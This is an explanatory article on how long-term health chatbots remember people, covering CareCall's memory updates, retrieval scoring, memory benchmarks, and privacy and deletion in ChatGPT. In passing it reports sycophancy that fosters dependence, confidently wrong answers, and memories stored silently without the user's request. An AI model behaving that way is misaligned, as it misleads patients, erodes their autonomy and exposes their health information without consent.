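# Long-term relationships with health chatbots: memory, personalisation and the risk of dependence

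## What a long-term health chatbot is and why it needs memory

A health chatbot is a program that converses with people about their health, by text or voice, to inform, coach, monitor or support them. Many handle only one question. A long-term health chatbot talks with the same person over weeks or months, in many separate conversations called sessions, and what the person said in earlier sessions shapes the later ones. Developers design these chatbots for problems that a single answer can't resolve, such as diabetes, chronic pain, depression or living alone in old age.

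NAVER, a South Korean internet company, has run its telephone service CareCall both with and without memory, so the service can help show what memory changes. Once a week, CareCall phones people who live alone and talks with them for two or three minutes about their daily lives. It started without memory in November 2021 and gained it in September 2022, according to *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024).

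In the spring of 2022, a hypothetical 74-year-old woman with chronic leg pain tells the chatbot by phone that her leg hurts and that she goes to a clinic for it. When it calls a week later, the conversation starts from scratch, so she can explain again or say she is fine and hang up. From that September, the software carries a short summary of what she has said into the next call, and the chatbot may ask, "How is your leg feeling?" When she says the treatment is over, the software removes the note about clinic visits. The language model is the same size as before and still talks like a social worker making a casual check-in, but NAVER trained it further on sample conversations that included stored facts.

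### Why nothing carries over by itself

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes in some text, computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If c is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

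These probabilities depend only on the input c and the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Talking to the model does not ordinarily change the parameters. (A company may later train a new model on old conversations, but that process is slow and general, and a poor way to retain details about one person.) So if c contains nothing about the woman's leg, what she said about it last week does not affect the reply.

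Within a single call, the chatbot seems to remember what the caller has said because the software sends the model the whole conversation so far at every turn. When the caller hangs up, that text is lost unless the developers have arranged to keep it.

They could in principle keep all of it and send it each time, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Three minutes of speech a week, at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, comes to some 23,000 words a year. That was too much for the models of 2022, but many current models could take it in easily. A person who types to a chatbot every evening and has connected ten years of lab results can still fill a large window. Some part of the system also has to save the text and send it to the model, because the window doesn't store anything, whatever its size.

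That part is long-term memory, which is information kept from earlier sessions and given to the model in later ones. If the store holds more than the model needs, the system also does retrieval, which means choosing which stored items to give the model for the current reply. With both in place, the model works as before, but c now consists of the developer's instructions, some notes about the person and the conversation so far.

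### Information, care and relationship

Health services had a version of this problem long before chatbots, because patients see many professionals and dislike repeating their story to each one. Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003), in *Continuity of care*, reviewed 583 documents from primary care, mental health, nursing and other fields to find out what people meant by "continuity". They defined it as the degree to which a patient experiences a series of separate healthcare events as coherent, connected and consistent with their medical needs and personal context. By this definition, a hospital with excellent handover procedures still fails to provide continuity if its patients don't experience their care that way. The review identified informational, management and relational continuity, which people who discuss chatbot memory often treat as the same thing.

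Continuity of information means using past events and personal circumstances to make today's care fit the person. The note about the leg is an example. Haggerty and colleagues observed that written records tend to cover the medical condition, while knowledge of a patient's preferences, values and situation usually builds up in the memory of the staff who deal with them. A chatbot has no such staff memory to draw on. If the stored note reads "leg pain" and omits that she refuses painkillers because they upset her stomach, the chatbot won't have that information in the next session.

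In its narrow sense, continuity of care means following a problem until it is resolved. Haggerty and colleagues call this management continuity, a consistent approach to a health condition that responds to the patient's changing needs. A chatbot that asks about the woman's leg each week doesn't provide this unless somebody notices that the leg has hurt for five weeks running and that the clinic appointment never took place, and then does something about it. In most of the municipalities that used CareCall, public officers did this by monitoring the call recordings and contacting people who reported skipped meals, poor sleep or health trouble, or who stopped answering. They did so before the chatbot had any memory, so the woman could have had decent continuity of care even without it.

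Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* that most health systems built on language models still treat each interaction as an isolated query. They add that developers who do plan for many sessions often focus on storing, retrieving and summarising past exchanges, and neglect the person's goals and whether anyone keeps track of them. Their perspective article draws on about 40 earlier studies and proposes a design without testing it in a trial. The distinction between remembering and following up does not depend on a trial, however, because a chatbot could keep a perfect transcript of every session and never ask whether the new tablets worked.

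Continuity of relationship is an ongoing therapeutic relationship between a patient and one or more providers. Haggerty and colleagues found that writers on primary care often describe it as an implicit contract in which the patient is loyal and the provider takes clinical responsibility. A chatbot can plausibly win a patient's loyalty, but clinical responsibility is harder to assign. A program cannot be held accountable for a missed diagnosis, so a company, a clinic or a city has to be.

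Markovich, Sela and Grinberg (2026) still use these categories in *Continuity of Care Across Hospital-to-Community Transitions*, and add that a failure in one can disrupt the others. *Continuity of care in UK primary care* is more doubtful, arguing that the framework predates the digital era and that informational and management continuity often blur in modern general practice. This is a fair criticism, since a shared record that flags an overdue blood test provides some of both. The distinction is still useful for chatbots because people can easily take "it remembers you" as a promise of all three.

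### Personalisation, alliance, attachment, dependence

Personalisation means fitting content, timing or manner to one person. It does not require long-term memory, since a chatbot can set a step target from a sign-up form and use a clock to time a reminder for after breakfast. Memory allows further personalisation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes automated calls to patients in which the system stores separate items about each person, such as long-term goals, and retrieves them for each new call. One sample item concerns a man whose main motivation is to live long enough to see his daughter marry.

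In psychotherapy research, a "working alliance" means that the helper and the person being helped agree on goals and tasks and share a bond. A patient can be very fond of a coach and still ignore every exercise the coach sets, but people who apply the term to chatbots sometimes consider only the bond.

Attachment is an emotional tie to the chatbot. Emotional dependence is a felt need for it, with distress at separation, to a degree that can harm the person's life. Attachment is not harmful in itself, and people are mostly better off for being attached to their family doctor, their dog or their allotment. Primary care values a patient's sense of "my doctor" because that tie is associated with better communication and trust. Suppose a man looks forward to a chatbot's call on Tuesdays, tells his sister about it afterwards and doesn't mind when the service is down for a week. He is attached,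 but the attachment isn't harming him. It has started to harm him if he gives up his walking group so as not to miss the call and can't sleep when it doesn't come.

### From relational agents to language models with memory

People can become attached to very simple programs. *Conversational Agents in Health Care* (Tudor Car, Dhinagaran and colleagues, 2020) traces health chatbots back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked with it. Relational agents, programs designed to build and keep a social relationship with a user over many sessions, appeared in the early 2000s. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the best-known early one, an animated exercise adviser called Laura. Scripted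 therapy chatbots for the phone followed, such as Woebot in 2017, which led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Research grew quickly but remained limited. Tudor Car and colleagues counted 3 publications from 2015 and 23 from 2018, and only 11 randomised controlled trials among the 47 reports they found.

In a scripted system, a human author writes and can check every line that a patient will read, but a patient who strays from the expected keywords gets an apology for not understanding. Language models can respond to almost anything, though no one writes or checks their replies in advance. The early general assistants retained nothing from one session to the next because, as Jo and colleagues explain, their makers designed them for single tasks such as writing code. The first memory features required users to state what the system should keep. The companion app Replika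 was a rare exception that stored things automatically, but it often lost the important ones. ChatGPT, the largest assistant, no longer relies on users to choose what it keeps. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes its memory as running continuously in the background and building a long-term profile of the user from ordinary conversation.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Public check-up calls are the simplest kind of product. NAVER (2026) says CareCall regularly checks people's health and emotional state through natural conversation and detects early warning signs. The service reached around 6,000 people in October 2022. By August 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone*, it had 30,000 users in 128 cities, counties and districts. NAVER says over half of South Korea's local governments have adopted it. The company has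 also taken it to Izumo, Japan, where nearly 30% of residents are 65 or older and care staff are scarce. In the deployments that Jo and colleagues studied, public officers had recommended CareCall to most users, and many users were poor and alone.

Coaching and therapy apps are available by download or subscription. The Google Health Coach came out of preview in May 2026, priced at $9.99 a month. It was initially available to owners of Google's Fitbit and Pixel watches. The coach runs on Google's Gemini models and begins with a conversation about the user's goals, routine, equipment and injuries. It then uses sleep and exercise data, and medical records if the user agrees, to send unprompted suggestions. Google speaks of an "ongoing relationship". Therapy apps include chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy and tools for periodic check-ins. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some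 of these span several sessions but find them narrow in scope.

General assistants have far more users than either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate health area inside ChatGPT in January, but among people with access to it, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in the app. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) therefore announced in July that American adults could connect Apple Health data and medical records and, with permission, use them in any conversation. ChatGPT can then take a food allergy into account when someone asks for a restaurant. It can also create memories from health conversations, though not directly from the connected records. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT a health question. Many of them may ask only once, but ChatGPT can now serve as a long-term health chatbot for anyone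 who keeps coming back, whether or not they set out to use it that way.

### The central tension

A health chatbot can't help people manage their blood pressure over six months if they stop using it in the second week. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites user studies in which people began to disclose personal concerns to language models only after trust had built up over time. It adds that most research on AI and mental health still consists of single-session or short studies, and that in the few with a later follow-up, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared. These are reasons to design chatbots that hold people's interest, most obviously through memory, regular check-ins and a warm manner.

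Those same features also give people a reason to return that is unrelated to their health. Lin and colleagues warn that constant direction or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest) may gradually erode a person's autonomy and encourage excessive dependence. They also warn that always deferring to the user can overburden someone who is tired or ill. Removing the chatbot's warmth and initiative would therefore not solve the problem.

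Usage figures also won't show whether a chatbot is helping someone or making them dependent. A man who talks to one every morning for a year may be managing his diabetes well, or he may no longer be able to decide what to eat without asking. Better data on habits may come from a study that Apple began in November, which Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports aims to recruit 200,000 people in the United States and find out how they use conversational health AI. But habits alone will not settle a case like that of Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old woman whom Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) describes. She lives alone with a talking doll that greets her when she comes home and sings to her, and she says she prefers it to people. The doll may fill hours that would otherwise be silent, or it may have made her neighbours easier to avoid. Finding out would require knowing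 what her days were like before she had it.

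## How a chatbot stores and updates what it knows about a person

A chatbot's long-term memory consists mostly of notes that software keeps about the person. During or after a session, the software picks out facts about the person, drops those it isn't allowed to keep, and stores the rest as short, dated notes. It compares the new notes with the old ones and changes or deletes whatever is no longer true. Before the next reply, it selects some of the notes and adds them to the model's input. Language models do several of these jobs, usually in separate calls with their own instructions. The model that talks to the person works only from the notes it receives, so it treats a mistake from an earlier step like any other fact.

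### CareCall's five topics and four operations

After each call, CareCall uses a language model to write a few short notes about the person, such as "leg pain" or "has a dog named Mimi". It keeps information on only five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and the places the person visits.

The developers chose these topics by studying calls. Jo and colleagues report that they reviewed 721 sessions with 100 users and found that people spoke in most detail about health, meals and sleep. Users were often frustrated when the chatbot forgot a bad back or an operation. The developers included visited places partly because public officers said that whether someone goes out or stays in all day matters a great deal in preventing lonely deaths. They removed family from an early version of the list because it was too sensitive a topic for people who live alone. They also removed hobbies after several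 users disliked the questions, one of them answering, "I don't have the luxury to have hobbies." They limited the detail to what a casual friend would remember, because it is unsettling when an acquaintance knows something as specific as the name of a grandson's nursery.

A list of notes that only ever grows will soon contain things that are no longer true. *Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) describes how CareCall deals with this. After each session, the software pairs every stored sentence m with every new sentence s, and a classifier gives each pair one of four labels:

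- PASS keeps m and drops s, because m already contains the information.
- REPLACE keeps s and drops m, because s contradicts m or adds to it. "Just got positive results from COVID test" replaces "Haven't got COVID tested yet".
- APPEND keeps both, because they are unrelated.
- DELETE drops both. "Cold is all better now" cancels "having a cold and taking medicine", and the chatbot needs neither.

The software first removes the old sentences marked REPLACE or DELETE and the new sentences marked DELETE. It then removes any new sentence that repeats a remaining old one, and stores what is left. It drops even the good news about the cold, because a model is more likely to bring up colds when its input contains a sentence about them.

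Choosing the right label takes some common sense. "Planning to see a doctor" and "went to the hospital" don't contradict each other, yet the second should normally replace the first. A classifier trained only on logical relations between sentences chose the right label for 71.5% of test pairs. Further training on 2,149 pairs labelled by people raised this to 84.1%, close to the 87.5% rate at which individual annotators matched the majority. A typical session in the data involves about ten pairs, so one or two labels could be wrong after every call. Some errors only leave two versions of the same remark in the store. Others leave a complaint there after the person has recovered. The label meant to prevent that, DELETE, was the rarest, at 5% of pairs.

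Even so, the researchers found in their evaluation that updating made the chatbot more engaging and more humanlike than versions that never changed a stored note, and the gap was wider in later sessions. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026) keeps the same four labels but replaces the classifier with written instructions to a language model.

The model does not have to use the surviving notes in the next call. Jo and colleagues started with 93 users who had the version with memory and had answered at least two of their first four weekly calls. Over ten weeks, the chatbot never mentioned a stored fact to 27 of them.

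### A general assistant's memory, rebuilt from outside

Companies don't fully explain how memory works in their large general assistants. *Remembering Is Not Enough* simulates months of conversation around a mental health crisis, using a memory system the researchers built from reverse-engineered accounts of consumer chatbots and technical reports on open models. They don't present the system as a copy of any product.

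One assistant can record or forget facts at the end of each session. Each new fact has to match an allowlist of permitted kinds of fact, which keeps incidental remarks out of long-term memory. The software dates every entry so that the model can work out how much time has passed. It files facts by topic and separates the latest update on each topic from the older ones.

The stored material then has to fit into 6,144 tokens, or roughly 4,600 English words. A core profile of facts about the user goes in first and can use up to 800 tokens. Summaries of recent sessions come next and get 2,500 tokens. The summary of the last session always goes in, followed by up to four older ones, and the oldest drop out first if space runs short. Another 400 tokens cover the previous day. Notes on each topic get up to 500 tokens, and the topic of the current conversation comes first. The software marks all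 of this as background so that the model doesn't treat it as a new message.

The profile, summaries and previous day can together use 3,700 tokens, which leaves room for only four full topic histories. The software also cuts each history down to its first entry, a middle one and the two most recent. If a person's back pain has flared up and settled ten times, the model receives only four entries about it.

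The researchers tested this memory with one synthetic user over 30 sessions. An automatic classifier checked each piece of advice against what was in memory at the time. Of 13 recommendations, 3 followed from the stored notes, 2 contradicted them and 8 did neither. ChatGPT 5.4-mini with a different memory store made 56 recommendations, 52 of which neither followed from its notes nor contradicted them. The test can't show which memory is better, because the numbers are tiny and the two runs also used different models. It does suggest that an assistant can keep good notes on someone and still give advice that has little to do with those notes.

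### Scoring what to retrieve

With a larger store, the software needs some way to rank the notes. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a formula for this in a simulated village of 25 computer-controlled characters, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of hours since the system last retrieved the note, so it halves about every six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the note when the system creates it. Relevance measures how close the note is in meaning to the current message. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The software then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value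 among the stored notes becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the original program, all three weights α are 1.

Suppose a man writes, "My knee hurts again. What can I take for it?" The store holds three notes about him, but the system has room to retrieve only two. Five weeks ago he mentioned an ulcer caused by ibuprofen, two weeks ago the end of his physiotherapy, and last week a birthday party. The system hasn't retrieved any of these notes since he mentioned them. The importance and relevance values below are invented but plausible. Each cell shows the raw value and then the rescaled one.

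| Stored note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen once gave him an ulcer | 0.015 → 0 | 4 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Knee pain settled after physiotherapy | 0.186 → 0.41 | 3 → 0 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.41 |
| Went to his granddaughter's birthday party | 0.431 → 1 | 7 → 1 | 0.20 → 0 | 2.00 |

The party and the physiotherapy go in, the ulcer stays out, and the model may well recommend ibuprofen.

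Much of the trouble comes from the importance rating. Under the original instruction, the model rates how poignant a memory is, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. That suits characters in a simulated village, but a drug reaction would rate low because it isn't very poignant. If the model rates medical risk instead, it might give the ulcer 10, the knee 5 and the party 1. The scores then become 1.58, 1.85 and 1.00, and the warning is retrieved. Rescaling is less extreme with hundreds of notes than with three, but an old fact that rarely comes up will still score low on recency.

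It is probably safer to put facts like the ulcer in a core profile that the model always receives. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested memory systems on 20 synthetic patients with chronic diseases, each with about 100 sessions over a year. One set of questions required open-ended answers that respected facts such as an allergy, a drug to avoid or a tight budget. Letta, a system that keeps a block of core facts permanently in the model's input, got 53% of these right, and no other method got more than 44%. With about 200 distracting sessions added per patient, Letta still got just under 50%, while the next best fell to 32%.

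### Four kinds of memory for mental health

A chatbot needs different ways of handling the information that a person has an ulcer, that they had a bad day, and that they might withdraw under stress. *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity* (Jewell, McAlister and colleagues, 2026) proposes four types of memory for mental health chatbots, each with its own rules.

Episodic memory holds dated events, such as an argument or a week of poor sleep. Semantic memory holds stable background, such as a person's job or the fact that they care for an ill parent. The chatbot should confirm these background facts from time to time, because an outdated one distorts how it interprets everything else. Pattern memory holds recurring ways of thinking, feeling and acting, such as withdrawing from friends when mood is low. State-responsive memory covers how the person is now, and the system normally discards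 it when the session ends.

Pattern memory is the riskiest kind to store because patterns are inferences that the person may never have stated. Under the proposed rules, a pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only if it recurs over several sessions and more than one source of evidence supports it. The person's answers to a structured questionnaire, or their confirmation when the chatbot asks, count for more than the model's inferences from conversation. If a later session contradicts an established pattern, the system should weaken it or begin to retire it, so that people aren't left with outdated labels. Jewell and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. Their sources of evidence also aren't fully independent, because a tired or agreeable person may say yes when a chatbot suggests that they tend to withdraw under stress.

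Signs of acute risk take priority over the other three types. Suppose a woman has an established pattern of withdrawing when caring for her ill mother becomes too much, and she has just told the chatbot about a stay in hospital. If she says she is tired, the chatbot can use all of this and ask how the caring is going. But if she says she sees no point in living, the same history could lead the chatbot to mistake her words for her usual withdrawal, so it should set the pattern aside and concentrate on crisis support. Crisis services likewise put immediate safety before a person's longer history. Jewell and colleagues want the priority to grow with the severity and clarity of the signs. Ordinary sadness shouldn't set off a crisis response, and after an ambiguous remark the chatbot should keep monitoring the person without treating the remark as an emergency.

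The paper's example is Yuna, a mental health chatbot that employers offer to staff. Several of the authors have professional and financial ties to Yuna, and three of the six work at the company behind it. They state that the example is not an independent evaluation, and nobody has tested whether organising memory this way improves health. The rules for retiring patterns still seem sensible, since without them one bad month could affect how the chatbot responds to someone for years.

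### Six weeks of knee pain

The man with the ulcer can show how the steps fit together. Suppose he talks to a health chatbot once a week.

| Week | What he says | What the memory should hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | His right knee hurts on the stairs. Ibuprofen once gave him an ulcer. His wife has a bad hip. | Right knee pain from week 1; ulcer from ibuprofen, in the core profile; the hip under his wife's name, if at all |
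| 2 | He has seen a doctor and started physiotherapy. | Knee pain, now in treatment |
| 3 | It is the left knee, and the chatbot has it wrong. | Left knee; "right" retired |
| 4 | The pain has gone and the physiotherapy is over. | Knee pain resolved, kept as history |
| 5 | He went to his granddaughter's birthday party. | No change to the knee |
| 6 | The knee hurts again, and he asks what he can take. | A second episode, two weeks after he reported the first one over |

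A chatbot's software can record a wife's hip problem as her husband's. It can also record a guess as a fact. If an older man mentions knee pain on the stairs, which suggests arthritis, a summariser may write "has arthritis" although nobody has diagnosed it. Three weeks later, the note looks like something he said. *PIA* (2026), which describes a memory system for a consumer health chatbot already in use, offers a partial remedy. The system retrieves each item with the person's own words, the time of the event and the time the person mentioned it. A model or a nurse can then see that "arthritis" is based on a remark about knee pain on the stairs.

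When a person corrects something they told a chatbot, the correction can later get lost. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured this kind of failure by checking the notes that reach the model rather than its replies. Their software gives each changeable fact a label, and a new value under the same label replaces the old one. They tested it mostly on facts such as meeting times, but it works the same way for a health fact such as which knee is affected. With correct labels, none of 1,200 sets of notes contained an outdated value. When the software ignored the labels, 70% did, usually alongside the current value. They made 80% of the facts change at least once, so everyday rates would be lower.

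In practice, software has to work out the labels itself, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It may file the correction under "leg" when the original is under "knee", so that both sides stay on record. When Deng and Sinchaisri made the software miss 20% of such links, outdated values reached the model 37% of the time. The software may also file a new fact under the wrong label and retire something unrelated, for example by replacing a note about his blood pressure tablets with "physiotherapy finished". At an error rate of 20%, the current value was missing for 22.5% of questions. The second mistake is probably worse for a health chatbot, because nothing shows that a note is missing, whereas two contradictory notes could at least prompt the chatbot to check with the user.

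When four small language models (at most 14 billion parameters) assigned the labels, they caught more of the revisions than a simple rule-based program but sometimes filed facts under the wrong label. The notes that reached the reply model were free of errors 56–64% of the time, compared with 78% for the rules. The largest current models may do better. Leaving the old values in and telling a small model to trust the most recent date raised the share of correct replies only from 63% to 65%, whereas removing the outdated values beforehand gave 84%.

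In week 4, CareCall's DELETE operation would remove both the knee pain and the news that it has gone. The chatbot then wouldn't ask about his healthy knee in week 5, but it would treat the pain's return in week 6 as a new complaint. A doctor would want to know that the pain came back two weeks after he reported it gone, and might ask whether he had kept up his exercises. The system could instead retire the note and keep it as history, as Deng and Sinchaisri's software does, but this helps him only if the system searches that history when an old complaint comes up again. Deng and Sinchaisri also warn that retiring a fact doesn't erase it, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who asks for deletion.

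The system also needs to record when events happened. In week 4, the man might say that the pain actually stopped the day after the previous session. A system that records only when he mentioned it will date the recovery almost a week late. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered the updates for 30% of their facts in the wrong order, the share of error-free notes fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the updates by the time the person gave, rather than by when they arrived, reversed the drop.

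By week 6, a model could also detect that the pain returned after the physiotherapy ended. This is only a candidate pattern under the rules of Jewell and colleagues, because it has happened once. The chatbot can ask him about it, but shouldn't yet store "knee pain returns when he stops exercising" as a fact.

### How current systems score

Researchers usually test memory by giving a system a long conversation and then asking questions about it. LongMemEval-S, one of the standard tests, has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens. According to *Stashbird* (2026), it tests whether a system can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time, handle changed facts and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. LoCoMo, another common test, uses conversations between two people over many sessions.

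Most such tests score only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck even when its notes mix old and new information. Newer tests are stricter. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which requires answers to avoid information that is no longer valid. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a system remembers a fact, updates it, forgets it on request and draws only conclusions that the evidence supports. Systems that kept longer passages with their context did better than those that stored short, isolated facts. This suggests that notes as terse as "leg pain" are a poor choice, because they lose the circumstances that a later correction may refer to. Even otherwise strong models did worst at reconstructing the order in which facts had changed. In the knee example, this would mean confusing pain that returned after treatment with pain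 that never went away.

Deng and Sinchaisri also tried their labelling method on 32 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. The models had no list of labels and had to invent their own, and they gave the old and new versions of a fact the same label for at most 2 of the 32. On LoCoMo, Deng and Sinchaisri put ten conversations into one store and asked about speakers who shared a first name. In 54% of cases, the notes included something from a namesake's conversation. A chatbot for one person has fewer namesakes to distinguish, but a father and son can share a name, and people often ask about their relatives' health.

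The distracting sessions in the tests by Wang and colleagues included such questions about relatives, along with general health queries. Every memory method ran on GPT-5.1, an older model by the end of 2026. Without distractions, Letta answered 51% of all questions correctly, while giving the model the entire raw history, with no memory system, scored 52%. With distractions, Letta fell to 42% and the raw history to 39%, so selecting notes helped a little once the record was cluttered. Questions about a patient's latest state or how it had changed were among the easier ones, but scores on them still ranged from 31% to 77% without distractions. On questions that required reasoning across three to five notes in sequence, the best method scored 32%, and 16% with distractions.

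Other recent health tests cover different parts of the cycle. *MedCache* (2026) tests whether systems can find one patient's facts among repeated measurements and outdated observations. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) also checks whether a chatbot corrects misreported values and keeps sensitive everyday details out of long-term memory. Both are closer to a health chatbot's work than questions about a stranger's holidays, though the second test uses simulated patients.

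Wang and colleagues also found that, depending on the method, between 60% and 92% of the systems' wrong answers were confident ones, where the model could have answered "I don't know". In a live conversation, the chatbot can also ask the user when its notes are unclear, for example to check whether the ulcer was his or his wife's before it suggests a painkiller.

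## Privacy and the user's control over health memories

A chatbot's combined notes on a user's health are more sensitive than any one of the chats they came from. Suppose a woman mentions in March that she teaches at the only school in her village, asks in May whether she can drink alcohol while taking a certain tablet, and asks in September how early a clinic opens. A stranger would learn little from one of those chats, but a note that combines them could identify her and suggest why she goes to the clinic.

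The software may also store details that would not normally go in a medical record. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 users and found that 52% of the entries contained psychological information. One entry recorded a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, but about one in six were not.

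A chatbot can also use memories in ways the person didn't expect. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use remembered details to write web searches, such as a dietary preference when someone looks for a restaurant. A search that mentioned a low-potassium diet could suggest to the search provider that the person has kidney disease.

Memory can also reveal one person's health information to others who share the device. If a grandson borrows the family tablet and asks for dinner ideas, the reply may mention his grandmother's diabetes. Without memory, he would have had to open and read her old chat to find out. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* lists shared family devices among the dangers of stored health data, though the researchers didn't test how often such disclosures happen.

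### What ChatGPT had stored

The same study, from September 2026, looked at what ChatGPT had kept. The data came from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their chat histories up to February 2026, a total of 179,057 conversations. Two thirds of the participants were men and more than three quarters were under 35, so the study provides almost no evidence about older patients. A language model sorted the conversations and memory entries by type of health information and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. Two researchers checked 200 cases and accepted 94% of the model's decisions.

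Personal health information appeared in 21% of the conversations and in 41% of the 7,051 memory entries, which belonged to 766 users. In 95% of cases, a keyword search found no request to remember anything in the message before the entry.

The 41% figure makes the stored memories sound more sensitive than they were. Over 60% of those health entries mainly gave an age, sex or occupation as context, and another 17% concerned habits such as diet and exercise. The model rated more than half of the health entries "no risk". It was also instructed to assume that any symptom or drug was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a man's question about his wife's hip could be counted as information about his own health. Dash and colleagues used the European Union's narrower legal definition of health data, and their figures work out at about 4% of entries. Even so, 35% of their users had some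 health information in memory.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into permanent traits. It gives examples, such as a note that the user has a persistent dry cough, but its counts don't show that this is typical. Symptoms were the main health content of about 3.4% of all conversations but only 1.8% of memory entries. Stigmatised conditions, which include mental illness, HIV and drug use, were the main health content of about 1.7% of conversations and 1.9% of memory entries, so ChatGPT was no more likely to store the most sensitive subjects than people were to raise them. Memory entries are still far easier to search than chats, because users with any entries averaged about nine, while the median user had 75 conversations.

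The study did not ask participants what they had expected. It relies instead on earlier research in which people assumed that what they typed would stay in one chat, and on an OpenAI help page that said users were in control of what ChatGPT remembered. The help pages also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so users who read them carefully had some warning. A notice in the app was supposed to inform everyone else, but it did not always appear when the researchers tested it.

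According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company began replacing the separate memory entries in June 2026 with the profile that ChatGPT now builds in the background. As far as the researchers could tell, users' exported files no longer contain the entries, so outsiders would struggle to repeat either audit.

### Presenting a chatbot as forgetful

People might talk more freely to a chatbot if they expect it to forget them. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* with 127 American adults, who each had two chats of a few minutes, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation. It introduced itself to the other 64 as a companion that would remember, and the screen showed their first chat above the second. One chat asked about loneliness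 and lost relationships and the other about hobbies, in random order.

When the chat about loneliness came first, people with the "stranger" rated their comfort in it at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.2 for those with the "companion". When the chat about hobbies came first, comfort didn't differ significantly, and people with the companion were keener to continue (5.5 against 4.4 after the first chat). Neither self-rated honesty nor the length of answers differed significantly between the groups.

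The researchers counted words but didn't read the answers, so they can't tell whether anyone revealed more. A stranger and a companion also differ in more than memory, and illness wasn't one of the topics. The result may be a reason for a health chatbot to start with easy subjects, or to leave memory off until the person has tried the chatbot.

One participant in the study by Cox and colleagues explained, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info." In fact, the researchers logged every message for debugging and word counts. This did little harm in a small study with ethics approval, but a company could use the same wording to get people to share secrets, and then store them. A chatbot that claims to forget should say exactly what it forgets and what the company keeps.

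### Seeing, correcting and deleting

Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, type in corrections and sometimes see which sources influenced a reply. OpenAI says the summary may omit details and the list of sources may be incomplete. Users can therefore find and fix many errors but can't confirm that a particular fact is gone.

The older version, which some users can still choose, keeps a list of separate memories. A list is easier to check but goes out of date. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a memory that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". For a health chatbot, an outdated record of an injury may do more harm than an incomplete summary, but a user who mainly worries about privacy could reasonably prefer the list.

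Deleting health information from ChatGPT takes more work than most people would guess. The table combines OpenAI's explanation of memory with the rules for connected medical records in its *Health in ChatGPT*.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the history | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | The original chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
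| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The information and its source |
| Turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it back on |
| Disconnects a medical record | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days | Anything from the record that already appears in a chat |

A woman who wants ChatGPT to forget a miscarriage may have to delete the memory, find every chat that mentions it and check her uploaded files. She would have to reread what she wrote at the time, which could be distressing.

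Deletion can also make advice worse. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a nurse suggested four vaccinations to a traveller. ChatGPT suggested a fifth because of lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. If the traveller had deleted those results, ChatGPT might not have suggested it, though one anecdote doesn't show how often this happens. Similarly, if the man whose ulcer came from ibuprofen deletes the note about it, the chatbot may recommend ibuprofen.

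A chatbot could explain this before it deletes the note. It could also offer to keep only "avoid ibuprofen", which reveals less about him than the ulcer does. But the model would then have no record of the ulcer when he asks about aspirin, which is also risky for someone who has had one.

### Keeping information out of memory

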